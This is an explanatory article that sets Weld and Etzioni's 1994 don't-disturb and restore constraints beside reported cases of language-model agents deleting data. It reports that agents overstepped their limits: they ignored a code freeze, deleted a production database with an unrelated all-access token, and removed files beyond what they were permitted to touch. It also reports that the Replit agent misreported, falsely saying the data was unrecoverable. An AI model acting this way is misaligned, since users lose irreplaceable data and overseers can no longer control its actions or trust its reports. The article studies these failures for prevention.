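# Don't-disturb constraints in 1990s planning research and harmful tool calls by language-model agents

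## Background: planners, softbots and language-model agents

A don't-disturb constraint forbids a software agent from making certain conditions false while it carries out an order. For example, a user might tell an agent to free some disk space but forbid it to delete any file that has no backup. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed such rules in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), along with a weaker kind, the restore constraint, which requires the agent to restore any such condition it has made false by the time it finishes. They designed these rules for planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions from explicit descriptions of what each action does. In most software agents in 2026, a language model instead writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model writes the next command based on the result. These agents have deleted files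 and databases that their users wanted to keep, which is the kind of harm Weld and Etzioni set out to prevent.

### Classical planning

Classical planning describes the world as a list of facts, called a state. The state of a small file system might list two files, paper.tex and figure.ps, in a directory named drafts, and a tape in the tape drive. By convention, any fact not listed is false, so neither file is on tape.

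An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the list. Three actions are enough for the example:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| archive(f) | file f exists; a tape is in the drive | f is on tape |
| delete(f) | file f exists | f no longer exists |
| delete-directory(d) | directory d exists | d no longer exists; for every file f, if f is in d, then f no longer exists |

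A goal is a condition that the final state must satisfy. Suppose the user wants paper.tex on tape and off the disk. One plan is archive(paper.tex) followed by delete(paper.tex). A planner can find it by working backwards. The file has to be on the tape, and only archive puts it there. Archive needs the file to exist, which it does in the initial state. The planner works on descriptions rather than the disk itself, and in the classical setting no command runs until the search has produced a complete plan.

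If the deletion ran before the archiving step, there would be nothing to copy. Planning researchers call this a threat, meaning that the effect of one action would make the precondition of another false. Planners of the early 1990s checked for threats whenever they added a step, and they could remove this one by requiring the deletion to come second. Weld and Etzioni's proposal extends that check from the conditions a plan needs to the conditions a user wants left alone.

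The last action in the table has a conditional effect, one that occurs only if some condition holds when the action runs. Deleting drafts destroys figure.ps only if figure.ps is in drafts, so a planner that also had an action for moving files could save figure.ps by moving it out first. Many Unix commands have conditional effects. For example, the files that `rm *` deletes depend on the directory in which it runs.

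The same action also gives the planner a second way to reach the goal, by archiving paper.tex and then deleting the whole directory. This plan fully satisfies the goal, but the user loses figure.ps. The goal contains no condition that would make the planner choose the first plan over the second.

### The University of Washington softbots

The problem was practical for Weld and Etzioni, because their group was building agents that ran real commands. Etzioni had launched the project in the fall of 1991 (Etzioni and Weld, 1994, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*). A softbot, short for software robot, acts by issuing commands to a computer system and interpreting the output. The group's first complete softbot was Rodney, which Etzioni, Lesh and Segal described in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report they began to circulate in November 1992. Rodney used some commands to change things,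 such as `mv` (move or rename a file), `compress` and `lpr` (print), and others to gather information, such as `ls` (list a directory) and `finger` (look up a user).

The team wrote a formal model of each command, more than forty in all. Each model listed the command's preconditions and effects, and separated effects that change the world from those that only give the softbot information. The model of `wc`, which counts the characters, words and lines in a file, required a readable file and had only informational effects.

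Users gave Rodney goals and left the choice of commands to its planner. They could ask it to display any new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", to keep every file in a shared directory readable by their group, or to compress at midnight all files over ten megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. The later Internet Softbot could also transfer files, log in to remote machines, send mail and query directory services. Etzioni and Weld's main example is a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU. The user fills in a form, which the softbot translates into a logical formula. The softbot then runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu` to find every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, asks the user to choose if there are several, and plans the delivery. By 1995, the softbot could also monitor disk utilization on request, though it rarely ran for more than a few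 days before it needed a reboot (Etzioni and Weld, 1995, *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*).

No softbot could start from a complete list of facts, because a university network held too many files and people were constantly renaming and deleting them. Etzioni and colleagues therefore gave Rodney a third truth value, "unknown", and let it alternate between planning and execution. For example, it might run `ls`, record the files it found, and continue planning. The planner of the Internet Softbot, which Weld, Golden and Etzioni present in *The XII Planner*, worked the same way. It dropped the convention that unlisted facts are false, but still assumed that the information it had was correct. To fetch all of a researcher's technical reports that were not already stored locally, the softbot had to find the researcher's host, see which reports were there and check the local disk before it could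 plan any downloads.

A softbot could also do damage while gathering information. Suppose it has to find the file named core-dump. A planner that treats this as an ordinary goal can achieve it by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and a later order to delete core-dump then destroys the paper. Rodney's goal language therefore had "find-out" goals, which the planner had to satisfy without changing the fact in question, and "hands-off" goals, which forbade a plan to change a fact at all. The team's example of a hands-off goal prevents Rodney from deleting any file. This is already close to a don't-disturb constraint, but it protects scratch files as firmly as irreplaceable ones.

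### The 1994 proposal and its assumptions

Weld and Etzioni took their title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They opened with two scenarios in which an agent carries out its orders but does damage. A construction robot, told to fill a pothole, repairs the road but leaves its steamroller, spilled oil and lumps of tar among the traffic. A softbot, told to bring disk utilization under 90 percent, deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without first copying them to tape. In their article on the Internet Softbot, Etzioni and Weld traced the danger to the ability to plan. They explained that a sound planner guarantees that its plan will achieve the goal, but many plans may do so, each with different side effects.

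*The First Law of Robotics* poses four questions:

1. How should one formalize the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions at a reasonable computational cost?
3. How should it resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
4. When should it prevent a human from harming herself?

Weld and Etzioni answered the first question with the two kinds of constraint and the second with an extended form of threat detection. For the third, they set a strict ranking in which a don't-disturb constraint overrides the user's order and the order overrides a restore constraint. They only sketched an answer to the fourth. One could extend the constraints to cover other people's actions, but the agent has no representation of those people's goals, and they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

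They considered three other ways to make an agent safe. One was a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how desirable they are. They conceded that this can express more than their constraints can, because it allows trade-offs between a small harm and a large benefit. But they objected that an agent with a utility function has to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan, whereas an agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that achieves the goal and breaks no rule.

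An agent could use general temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at which time, to prove that an action is harmless before taking it. Weld and Etzioni called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. Existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time were too slow for the two researchers' purposes.

The remaining option was to build a reactive agent, which responds directly to its surroundings without planning, and to design it carefully enough that its responses are safe. But this would take a lot of engineering, because a general-purpose agent serves many goals. Someone would have to design safe responses for each goal, then repeat the work for every user with a different idea of harm.

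To keep their own approach tractable, Weld and Etzioni adopted the standard assumptions of classical planning and added one about how to describe actions:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state. In the disk example, it has a record of every file and of whether that file is on tape.
- The agent is the only cause of change. No user saves a file, and no other program writes one, while the plan is running.
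- Actions are atomic and predictable. Each happens as an indivisible unit, with effects that follow with certainty from the action and the state, so a deletion never stops halfway.
- The description of an action lists every fact that the action changes. The planner has no general rules from which it could derive further consequences. If a fact such as "the directory is empty" matters, the description of a deletion must state when the deletion makes it true.

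Weld and Etzioni's own softbots routinely worked in environments that violated two of these assumptions, a static world and complete information. Etzioni and colleagues wrote that a complete and correct model of a real software environment is impossible to provide, because such environments are too large and change too often. At the end of their 1994 paper, Weld and Etzioni listed how to weaken the two assumptions as the most important open question. They also did not claim to have found the right way to formalize harm. In July 1994 they described the safety ideas as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented", so the paper's examples illustrate a design and do not report the behavior of a running softbot.

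### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot change a file on its own. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything around the model that connects it to the world. The smallest harness in the sample has roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the Bash command line, while the harness of Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools.

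*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as `ls`. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and a single request from the user can lead to hundreds of calls.

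A worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* begins with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then asks for the source file and the test file. In the next round it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes, and it ends with a short text reply. The model wrote the edit only after the harness had added the two files to the prompt, so no person or program could have inspected the edit when the first command ran.

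This alternation of reasoning and acting is called ReAct, and Barbaste and colleagues say that it underpins most current agent architectures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) praises its adaptability, since the agent can change direction after any result, but criticizes its lack of advance planning. *VReAct* (2026) compares choosing actions turn by turn to a greedy policy, which takes whatever action looks best at the moment and can do badly over a long task. In this respect, a language-model agent is more like the reactive agents that Weld and Etzioni rejected than like their planner. Their objection to reactive agents is now somewhat weaker, because the same model can serve many goals without separate engineering for each. A user with an unusual idea of harm can also describe it in the prompt in plain English, though the agent may not comply.

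Language-model agents can write plans. Codex has a tool that the model uses to record and update a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the user's source files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A person can read and correct such a plan, but it is a statement of intentions in ordinary language, without the lists of effects that a 1990s planner used to find threats, and the agent may depart from it.

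Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents keep to their declared plans. Three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, each declared a plan and then acted in an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether the declared steps appeared in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model, 12 to 25 percent of runs kept to the plan on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and 42 to 68 percent did on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Agents followed long plans least often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73 percent of its shortest plans, 39 percent of those with four or five steps and 6 percent of those with more than ten. Approving a plan in advance is therefore weak protection if a plain ReAct loop then executes it. However, the harness can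 enforce a plan's structure, and when Oota and colleagues built executors that did this, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 36 to 44 percent.

The softbots also sometimes issued their first command before they had a complete plan, but they had a model of every command they could issue, so the planner could examine a command's listed effects before running it. The definition of Codex's shell tool that Bolin prints has a one-line description and fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. It does not list preconditions or effects, and the tool can run any command that the shell accepts.

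*VReAct* points out that in the plain ReAct design, no component outside the loop can reject what the model produces. Commercial harnesses add such a component. Developers who build on Anthropic's harness can intercept a tool call and change or block it before it runs. A check at that point can use the text of the requested command and what has happened so far, but not the commands that will follow, because the model has not yet written them.

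## Destructive tool calls by language-model agents

Since 2025, users of language-model agents have described losing databases, lecture notes and whole home directories to commands they never asked for. The cases below are accidents, in which the user gave a legitimate order and no outsider interfered. They differ from attacks, in which a third party steers the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, and from misuse, in which the user orders the damage. Weld and Etzioni designed their constraints for accidents. Because the user chooses the constraints, they do not protect against a user who wants to do harm.

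### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe a program and an AI agent writes and runs it. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, mentions eleven warnings in capital letters.

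The agent kept changing code during the freeze. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. Lemkin announced the loss on July 18. The development version of the app used the same database as the live one, though his team had assumed it had its own, so a command issued during development acted directly on live data.

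The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and its false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

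Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the company started giving each app separate databases for development and production (the live system) and planned to compensate Lemkin. Replit's *Development and production* describes a setup in which the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

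This case calls for caution for two reasons. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how the agent went from the empty queries to the deletion. The Stack also considered "production" a somewhat inflated term for a project Lemkin had built quickly to test the platform.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the following sequence:

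1. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program use an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The team had created this token to add and remove web domains.
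5. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and the volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

The token worked because it gave access to everything in the Railway account. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

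When users deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Requests sent through the API, the interface for programs, deleted the volume immediately with no undo. Nothing in the text of the request indicated this difference. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Reports give different dates for the deletion. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane wrote that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of April 23. The correct date is therefore April 24, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives.

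They also disagree about how much PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote his article, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

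On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Railway confirmed the restoration in an email to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss", which matches the situation before April 27. The later statements by Crane and Railway outweigh that entry, so the lasting harm was probably the disruption and the weekend of manual work.

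### Windows junctions, September 2026

A developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The developer asked the agent to refresh the project's mirror, a second copy for testing. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, whose Russian title quotes the agent's later message that it had broken something.

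The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other locations on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script did not delete the junctions but followed them into the live project's folders and deleted their contents.

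According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The run took 103 seconds. It also reached the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git stores a project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described the file history as unrecoverable. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished.

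The agent's script would have been safe on a disk where the planning example's description of delete-directory was complete. On this disk, the description needed another conditional effect: if the directory contains a junction and the command follows it, the command also deletes the files in the junction's target.

The evidence comes from one developer, whose Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The website of cc-safe-setup, a set of safety add-ons for Claude Code, lists a user report of the same mechanism, in which a junction made a project folder point to the user's home directory and the agent deleted everything there.

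### Lecture notes, photos and home directories

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks after Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. He had asked it to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported on November 6 that he had recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to November 4 and credits the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

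Early in 2026, Nick Davidov, who founded a venture capital firm, used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organize his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the agent deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. Docker sells software for isolating programs from one another, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

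Docker also describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a directory named `~` and then tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. In a Unix shell, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home directory, and the shell makes the substitution before `rm` starts, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Quotation marks around the name would have prevented this.

Users have reported similar incidents with OpenAI's Codex. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described telling Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory. It began deleting files across the entire C: drive, about 700 GB in all, and the user noticed only when Windows denied permission to delete some of them. Another user in the thread had moved the Downloads folder and other personal folders to a second drive to save space.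 The user then asked Codex to move some source code to that drive, and it deleted about 240 GB from the relocated Downloads folder, as well as other data.

Many of these deletions began as clean-up. The agent was trying to remove an old mirror, or a directory it had created by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported another case, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Restore constraints also call for clean-up, but an agent cleaning up after itself needs to know which things it made, and in these cases the agent misidentified them.

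### The agents' explanations

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Replit's agent said it had panicked when it saw the empty queries. Many headlines called such statements confessions.

An agent's explanations of a destructive action are poor evidence of why it acted. The model wrote them afterward, in answer to an accusing question, with the outcome already in the transcript. Anyone with that transcript could have written a similar explanation. Live Science adds that agents can produce text that appeases the user. In the Replit case, the agent described its own "catastrophic failure" but also wrote, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged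 what it said.

Text the model produced before the call is better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a post on Cursor's forum, includes a log of the agent's reasoning. The agent wrote that a build folder might not be completely empty, then issued the recursive delete commands that destroyed the user's files. A log like this shows what step the agent was attempting, although a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its next command.

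### What was missing

The three best-documented cases differ in which safeguards were absent:

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Windows junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated prohibition | Present: the code freeze | Partly present: a rule about Git commands | Uncertain: only one outlet mentions it |
| Obedience to it | Missing | Uncertain: the rule did not mention volumes | Missing in effect, if there was a prohibition |
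| Correct knowledge of the state | Unknown | Probably missing: the volume held live data | Missing: 614 folders were junctions |
| Knowledge of the call's effects | Unknown | Probably missing: the call also removed backups | Missing: the script deleted through junctions |
| Limits on access | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| A usable backup | Present | Present, at the hosting company | Missing |

The Replit and family-photo incidents are the clearest cases of disobedience. Lemkin had stated the prohibition repeatedly, and Davidov had named the only files the agent was allowed to delete. Better wording would probably not have helped either user. They needed a control outside the model that could block the command, and SaaStr wrote that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

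Even a mode meant to restrict an agent to planning can fail. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in Cursor's version of this mode.

The PocketOS agent also had rules, and Crane considered them violated. But the rule the agent quoted to him forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. The agent instead sent a request to a hosting company's API, which the rule's wording did not cover, although its purpose clearly did. A don't-disturb constraint protecting the production database would apply to both Git commands and API requests, provided that something could work out what each would change.

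The junction case shows that an agent may need accurate knowledge of the disk to obey an instruction. Cross writes that the developer had explicitly told Claude Code to modify only the test copy. Antipov does not mention this instruction. If the developer did give it, the agent broke it even though its script targeted the right folder. A more obedient model with the same mistaken understanding of the disk would have run the same script.

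An agent can be ignorant of the state or of an action's effects, and the two call for different checks. To learn about the state, such as whether a volume belongs to staging or production, the agent could look it up before acting. Inspecting the volume would not reveal whether deleting it also deletes its backups, but according to Crane, this was in Railway's documentation. In the `~` case, the agent could have known every file on the disk and still made the mistake, because it didn't know a rule of the shell.

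All three cases lacked limits on access. Replit's agent could write to the only database, and the PocketOS agent found a token that gave access to the whole hosting account. On the developer's Windows machine, nothing confined the script to the mirror. Such limits work even when the agent doesn't understand what the user wants. If the PocketOS token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion regardless of what the agent guessed.

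The last safeguard largely determined whether the loss was permanent. Baude, Lemkin and Crane got their data back because a copy existed that the agent had not destroyed. The developer's Git history was a kind of backup, but it sat in the same folder as the files it was supposed to protect. Recovery did not prevent all of the harm. PocketOS's customers still spent a weekend without their records, and the copy restored on Monday came too late to help people who had been waiting for cars on Saturday.

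### Why incident counts do not give a rate

These cases show how such accidents happen but not how often, and larger collections have the same limitation. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products for AI systems, but an independent collection would also lack a count of the tasks that agents carried out over the same period. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 188 cases came from ten million tasks, and about one in 53 million if they came from ten billion.

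The numerator is also uncertain, because a collection includes only the accidents that somebody noticed, attributed to an agent and made public. A user who restores a deleted file in a minute has little reason to post about it, and a company may prefer to keep a serious loss quiet. Dramatic cases, however, appear many times. The PocketOS deletion is in at least two incident databases, with different accounts of the damage, so anyone combining such sources has to remove duplicates. Some entries, like the junction case, rest on a single post that readers can no longer check.

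For the same reasons, readers cannot use incident counts to rank models or identify a trend. Most of the cases above involve Claude models, but that could reflect how many people use them for this work and how much access those people grant them. A rising count could mean that agents have become more likely to make destructive calls, or that more people use them.

To measure how often an agent makes destructive tool calls, a tester has to run it many times on known tasks and count the failures. To test for accidents, the tester should give harmless instructions in an environment containing things the agent could plausibly destroy, such as a junction to live files or a database shared between testing and production. The tester can then compare the environment before and after each run and count the protected items that have disappeared. The tester should also record the share of tasks completed,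 because an agent could avoid deleting anything by doing nothing.

Measuring how often rare accidents happen takes many runs. If an agent destroys nothing in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3 percent, and it takes about 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. The result applies only to tasks and environments like those in the test.

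When Crane reported the deletion of the PocketOS database, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it should not be possible and that the company had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which has a fixed set of tools and stages every destructive operation for the user to review. Tests of that agent would not have covered the request that deleted the database, because a different company's agent sent it directly to the API.

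## What a don't-disturb constraint says

Weld and Etzioni wrote a don't-disturb constraint as dont-disturb(C), where C, the condition to be protected, is a logical sentence such as "f is a file". The letter f is a variable that can stand for anything on the system, so one constraint covers every file on the disk.

### The definition

Suppose the agent carries out the actions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in that order. W₀ is the description of the world before the first action, and Wⱼ is the description after action number j. A substitution, written θ, replaces the variable in C with the name of a particular thing. If C is "f is a file" and θ replaces f with paper.tex, the result, Cθ, is the instance "paper.tex is a file". The actions satisfy dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

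> if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. The constraint means that every instance of the condition that was true in the starting state, W₀, must still be true after each action. Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends on what was true in W₀.

The instance has to be true after every action in the plan. An agent that deletes a file and later puts it back has broken the constraint, although a restore constraint would allow this. If a planner leaves the order of some actions open, every order it allows has to satisfy the constraint.

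Weld and Etzioni limited C to sentences without functions. A function picks out one thing by way of another, as in "the newest backup of f". The sentence may still use "and", "or" and "not". Their main example forbids the deletion of files that have no copy on tape:

> dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition reads "f is on tape, or f is still a file". Deletion does not appear in the condition, which is false only when f is neither on tape nor on the disk. Deleting a file that has no tape copy makes it false. If a file is both on tape and on the disk, the agent may erase the tape copy or delete the file from the disk, but not both. A user who wants to keep both copies needs a separate constraint for the tape.

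### A disk that is too full

Suppose a 100 GB disk holds 95 GB, and the user orders the agent to bring it below 90. Among the files are a 6 GB paper that is not on tape, a 4 GB dataset that is, and 3 GB of scratch files that are also on tape. The agent has to free more than 5 GB. Deleting the dataset alone would leave 91 GB, and deleting the scratch files alone would leave 92, but three other plans carry out the order:

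| Plan | Disk afterwards | "On tape, or still a file" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the paper | 89 GB | False for the paper after the deletion | Violates the constraint |
| Delete the dataset and the scratch files | 88 GB | True throughout, because both are on tape | Complies |
| Archive the paper, then delete it | 89 GB | True throughout, because the paper is on tape before it leaves the disk | Complies |

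In the first plan, the paper's instance is true in W₀ because the paper is a file. Deleting the paper makes both halves of the "or" false. In the second plan, the agent can delete the two items in either order because the tape copies exist from the start. In the third, the archiving step makes the first half true, so the "or" stays true when the deletion makes the second half false.

The constraint does not rank the two plans that comply. A user who is about to revise the paper would prefer the plan that removes the dataset from the disk, but would have to say so separately. The constraint also cannot express "as little as possible". Weld and Etzioni discussed this gap because some orders cannot be carried out without using something up. They suggested another kind of constraint, min-consume, for valuable resources, but warned that an agent might have to examine every plan to find the one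 that uses the least.

A more recent approach has the planner minimize unrequested changes, so that nobody has to list what matters. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and McIlraith define a side effect as any change that the goal did not call for. In the simplest version of their method, the best plan is the one with the fewest side effects. In the full-disk example, that plan destroys the paper, because it changes only one fact, that the paper is a file, while each of the other plans changes at least two. Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge that a plain count does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and they mention weighting some facts more than others. A don't-disturb constraint needs no weights, but the user has to know in advance which combination of facts would be a loss.

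### Damage that already exists

The constraint does not protect an instance that is false in the reference state. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a user called Gore, whose files the agent must keep unreadable to others. If Gore's `.plan` file, a short public notice in a Unix home directory, is already readable when the agent receives the order, the agent can leave it that way but must not make any more of the files readable.

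The same holds for their example of an agent that must never handle a gun. If this rule is written as a don't-disturb constraint, its condition is "the agent is not holding a gun", so an agent already holding one when it receives the order does not have to put it down.

This leniency lets users keep adding don't-disturb constraints without checking them against each other, because an agent that takes no action complies with all of them. If n is 0, there is no Wⱼ to check. Rules that require conditions to be true can contradict each other, as "keep the door open" and "keep the door closed" do, and if the rules are written in a rich enough logic, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of them is consistent. The don't-disturb versions of the two door rules don't conflict, because only the one that matches the door's initial state applies.

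Consistency does not guarantee that the agent can carry out the order. A user who adds dont-disturb(isa(f, file)) forbids every deletion, which rules out all three plans for the full disk. A don't-disturb constraint takes priority over the order, so the agent has to refuse unless it can free space another way, such as by compressing the dataset.

### Files created after the start

A file created after the order was neither on tape nor a file in W₀, the state when the order was given. The condition was therefore false for that file in W₀, so the agent may delete the file as soon as it appears. This was harmless under the 1994 assumption that the agent was the only cause of change, since any new file would be the agent's own. It was even useful, because the agent could delete its temporary files without archiving them first.

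A don't-disturb constraint protects only what was true when the user gave the order, which can cause harm when a person works in the same folders as the agent. Suppose a user gives an order at nine o'clock and saves a new chapter at ten. If the agent deletes the chapter at eleven, it has complied with the constraint. Changes to existing files cause a similar problem. If a paper was on tape at nine and the user rewrote half of it at ten, "the paper is on tape" may still be true in the agent's description, although the tape holds only the old version. A condition that distinguished versions would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it. Klassen and McIlraith note the same limit in their own method, which can protect only distinctions that the planner's vocabulary can express.

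The gap affects only some conditions. The tape constraint has it because its condition is false of anything not yet created. But "f is not readable by others" is already true of a file that does not exist, so a constraint with that condition also covers files that appear later.

In long sessions, it is also unclear when "the start" is. Weld and Etzioni took it to be the moment when the agent receives a command, but a conversation with a language-model agent may contain hundreds of commands. If the reference state stays fixed at the start of the session, a constraint like the one for tape doesn't protect anything created later. Jason Lemkin built his Replit app over nine days, so a reference state from the first day would have left out whatever he added to the database afterwards. If each new message resets the reference state, it includes those records but also any damage the agent has done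 in the meantime, which then counts as normal.

The paper contains a stricter rule that would close some of these gaps. Before giving the formula, Weld and Etzioni explain in prose that a sequence of actions satisfies the constraint if "none of the actions make C false". Deleting the user's new chapter does make an instance of C false, so by this sentence it is a violation, although by the formula it is not. To match the prose, the formula would have to compare each state with the one just before it:

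> if Wⱼ₋₁ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Any sequence that satisfies this version also satisfies the original, because an instance that is true at the start and stays true after every step is true throughout. But a sequence that satisfies the original may violate the stricter version. Under the stricter version, the agent would have to archive its own temporary files before deleting them, and if it made Gore's `.plan` file unreadable for a moment, it could not make the file readable again.

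Comparing neighboring states also helps to establish who caused a change. The original formula refers only to states. If the user deletes an unarchived file while the agent is working, the next Wⱼ no longer contains it, and the agent's actions fail the test even though the agent never touched the file. Klassen and McIlraith discuss the same weakness in methods that penalize any distance from the initial state. They quote a warning from Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent penalized this way would resist changes made by other agents and by nature. The problem does not arise in classical planning, because only the agent acts. On a shared disk, the agent would have to count only the differences between the states immediately before and after each of its own actions.

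### Does dont-disturb(P and not P) freeze P?

To show how far the guarantee of consistency goes, Weld and Etzioni give an extreme example:

> dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". They call this constraint perfectly legal and say it requires the agent to leave the truth value of every instance of P unchanged. If P(x) is "x is readable", the agent could not make an unreadable file readable or a readable one unreadable.

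Read literally, the formula does not give this result. It protects only instances of the condition that are true in W₀, and there are none, because no file is both readable and not readable. The constraint therefore protects nothing, and the agent may change the permissions of any file.

The claim does hold if the agent treats the two halves as separate conditions. The first half then requires files that start out readable to stay readable, and the second requires files that start out unreadable to stay unreadable. Weld and Etzioni probably meant this reading. When they estimate how much computation it takes to check constraints, they assume that each constraint is in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause uses only "or" and "not". A program can easily check constraints in this form one clause at a time.

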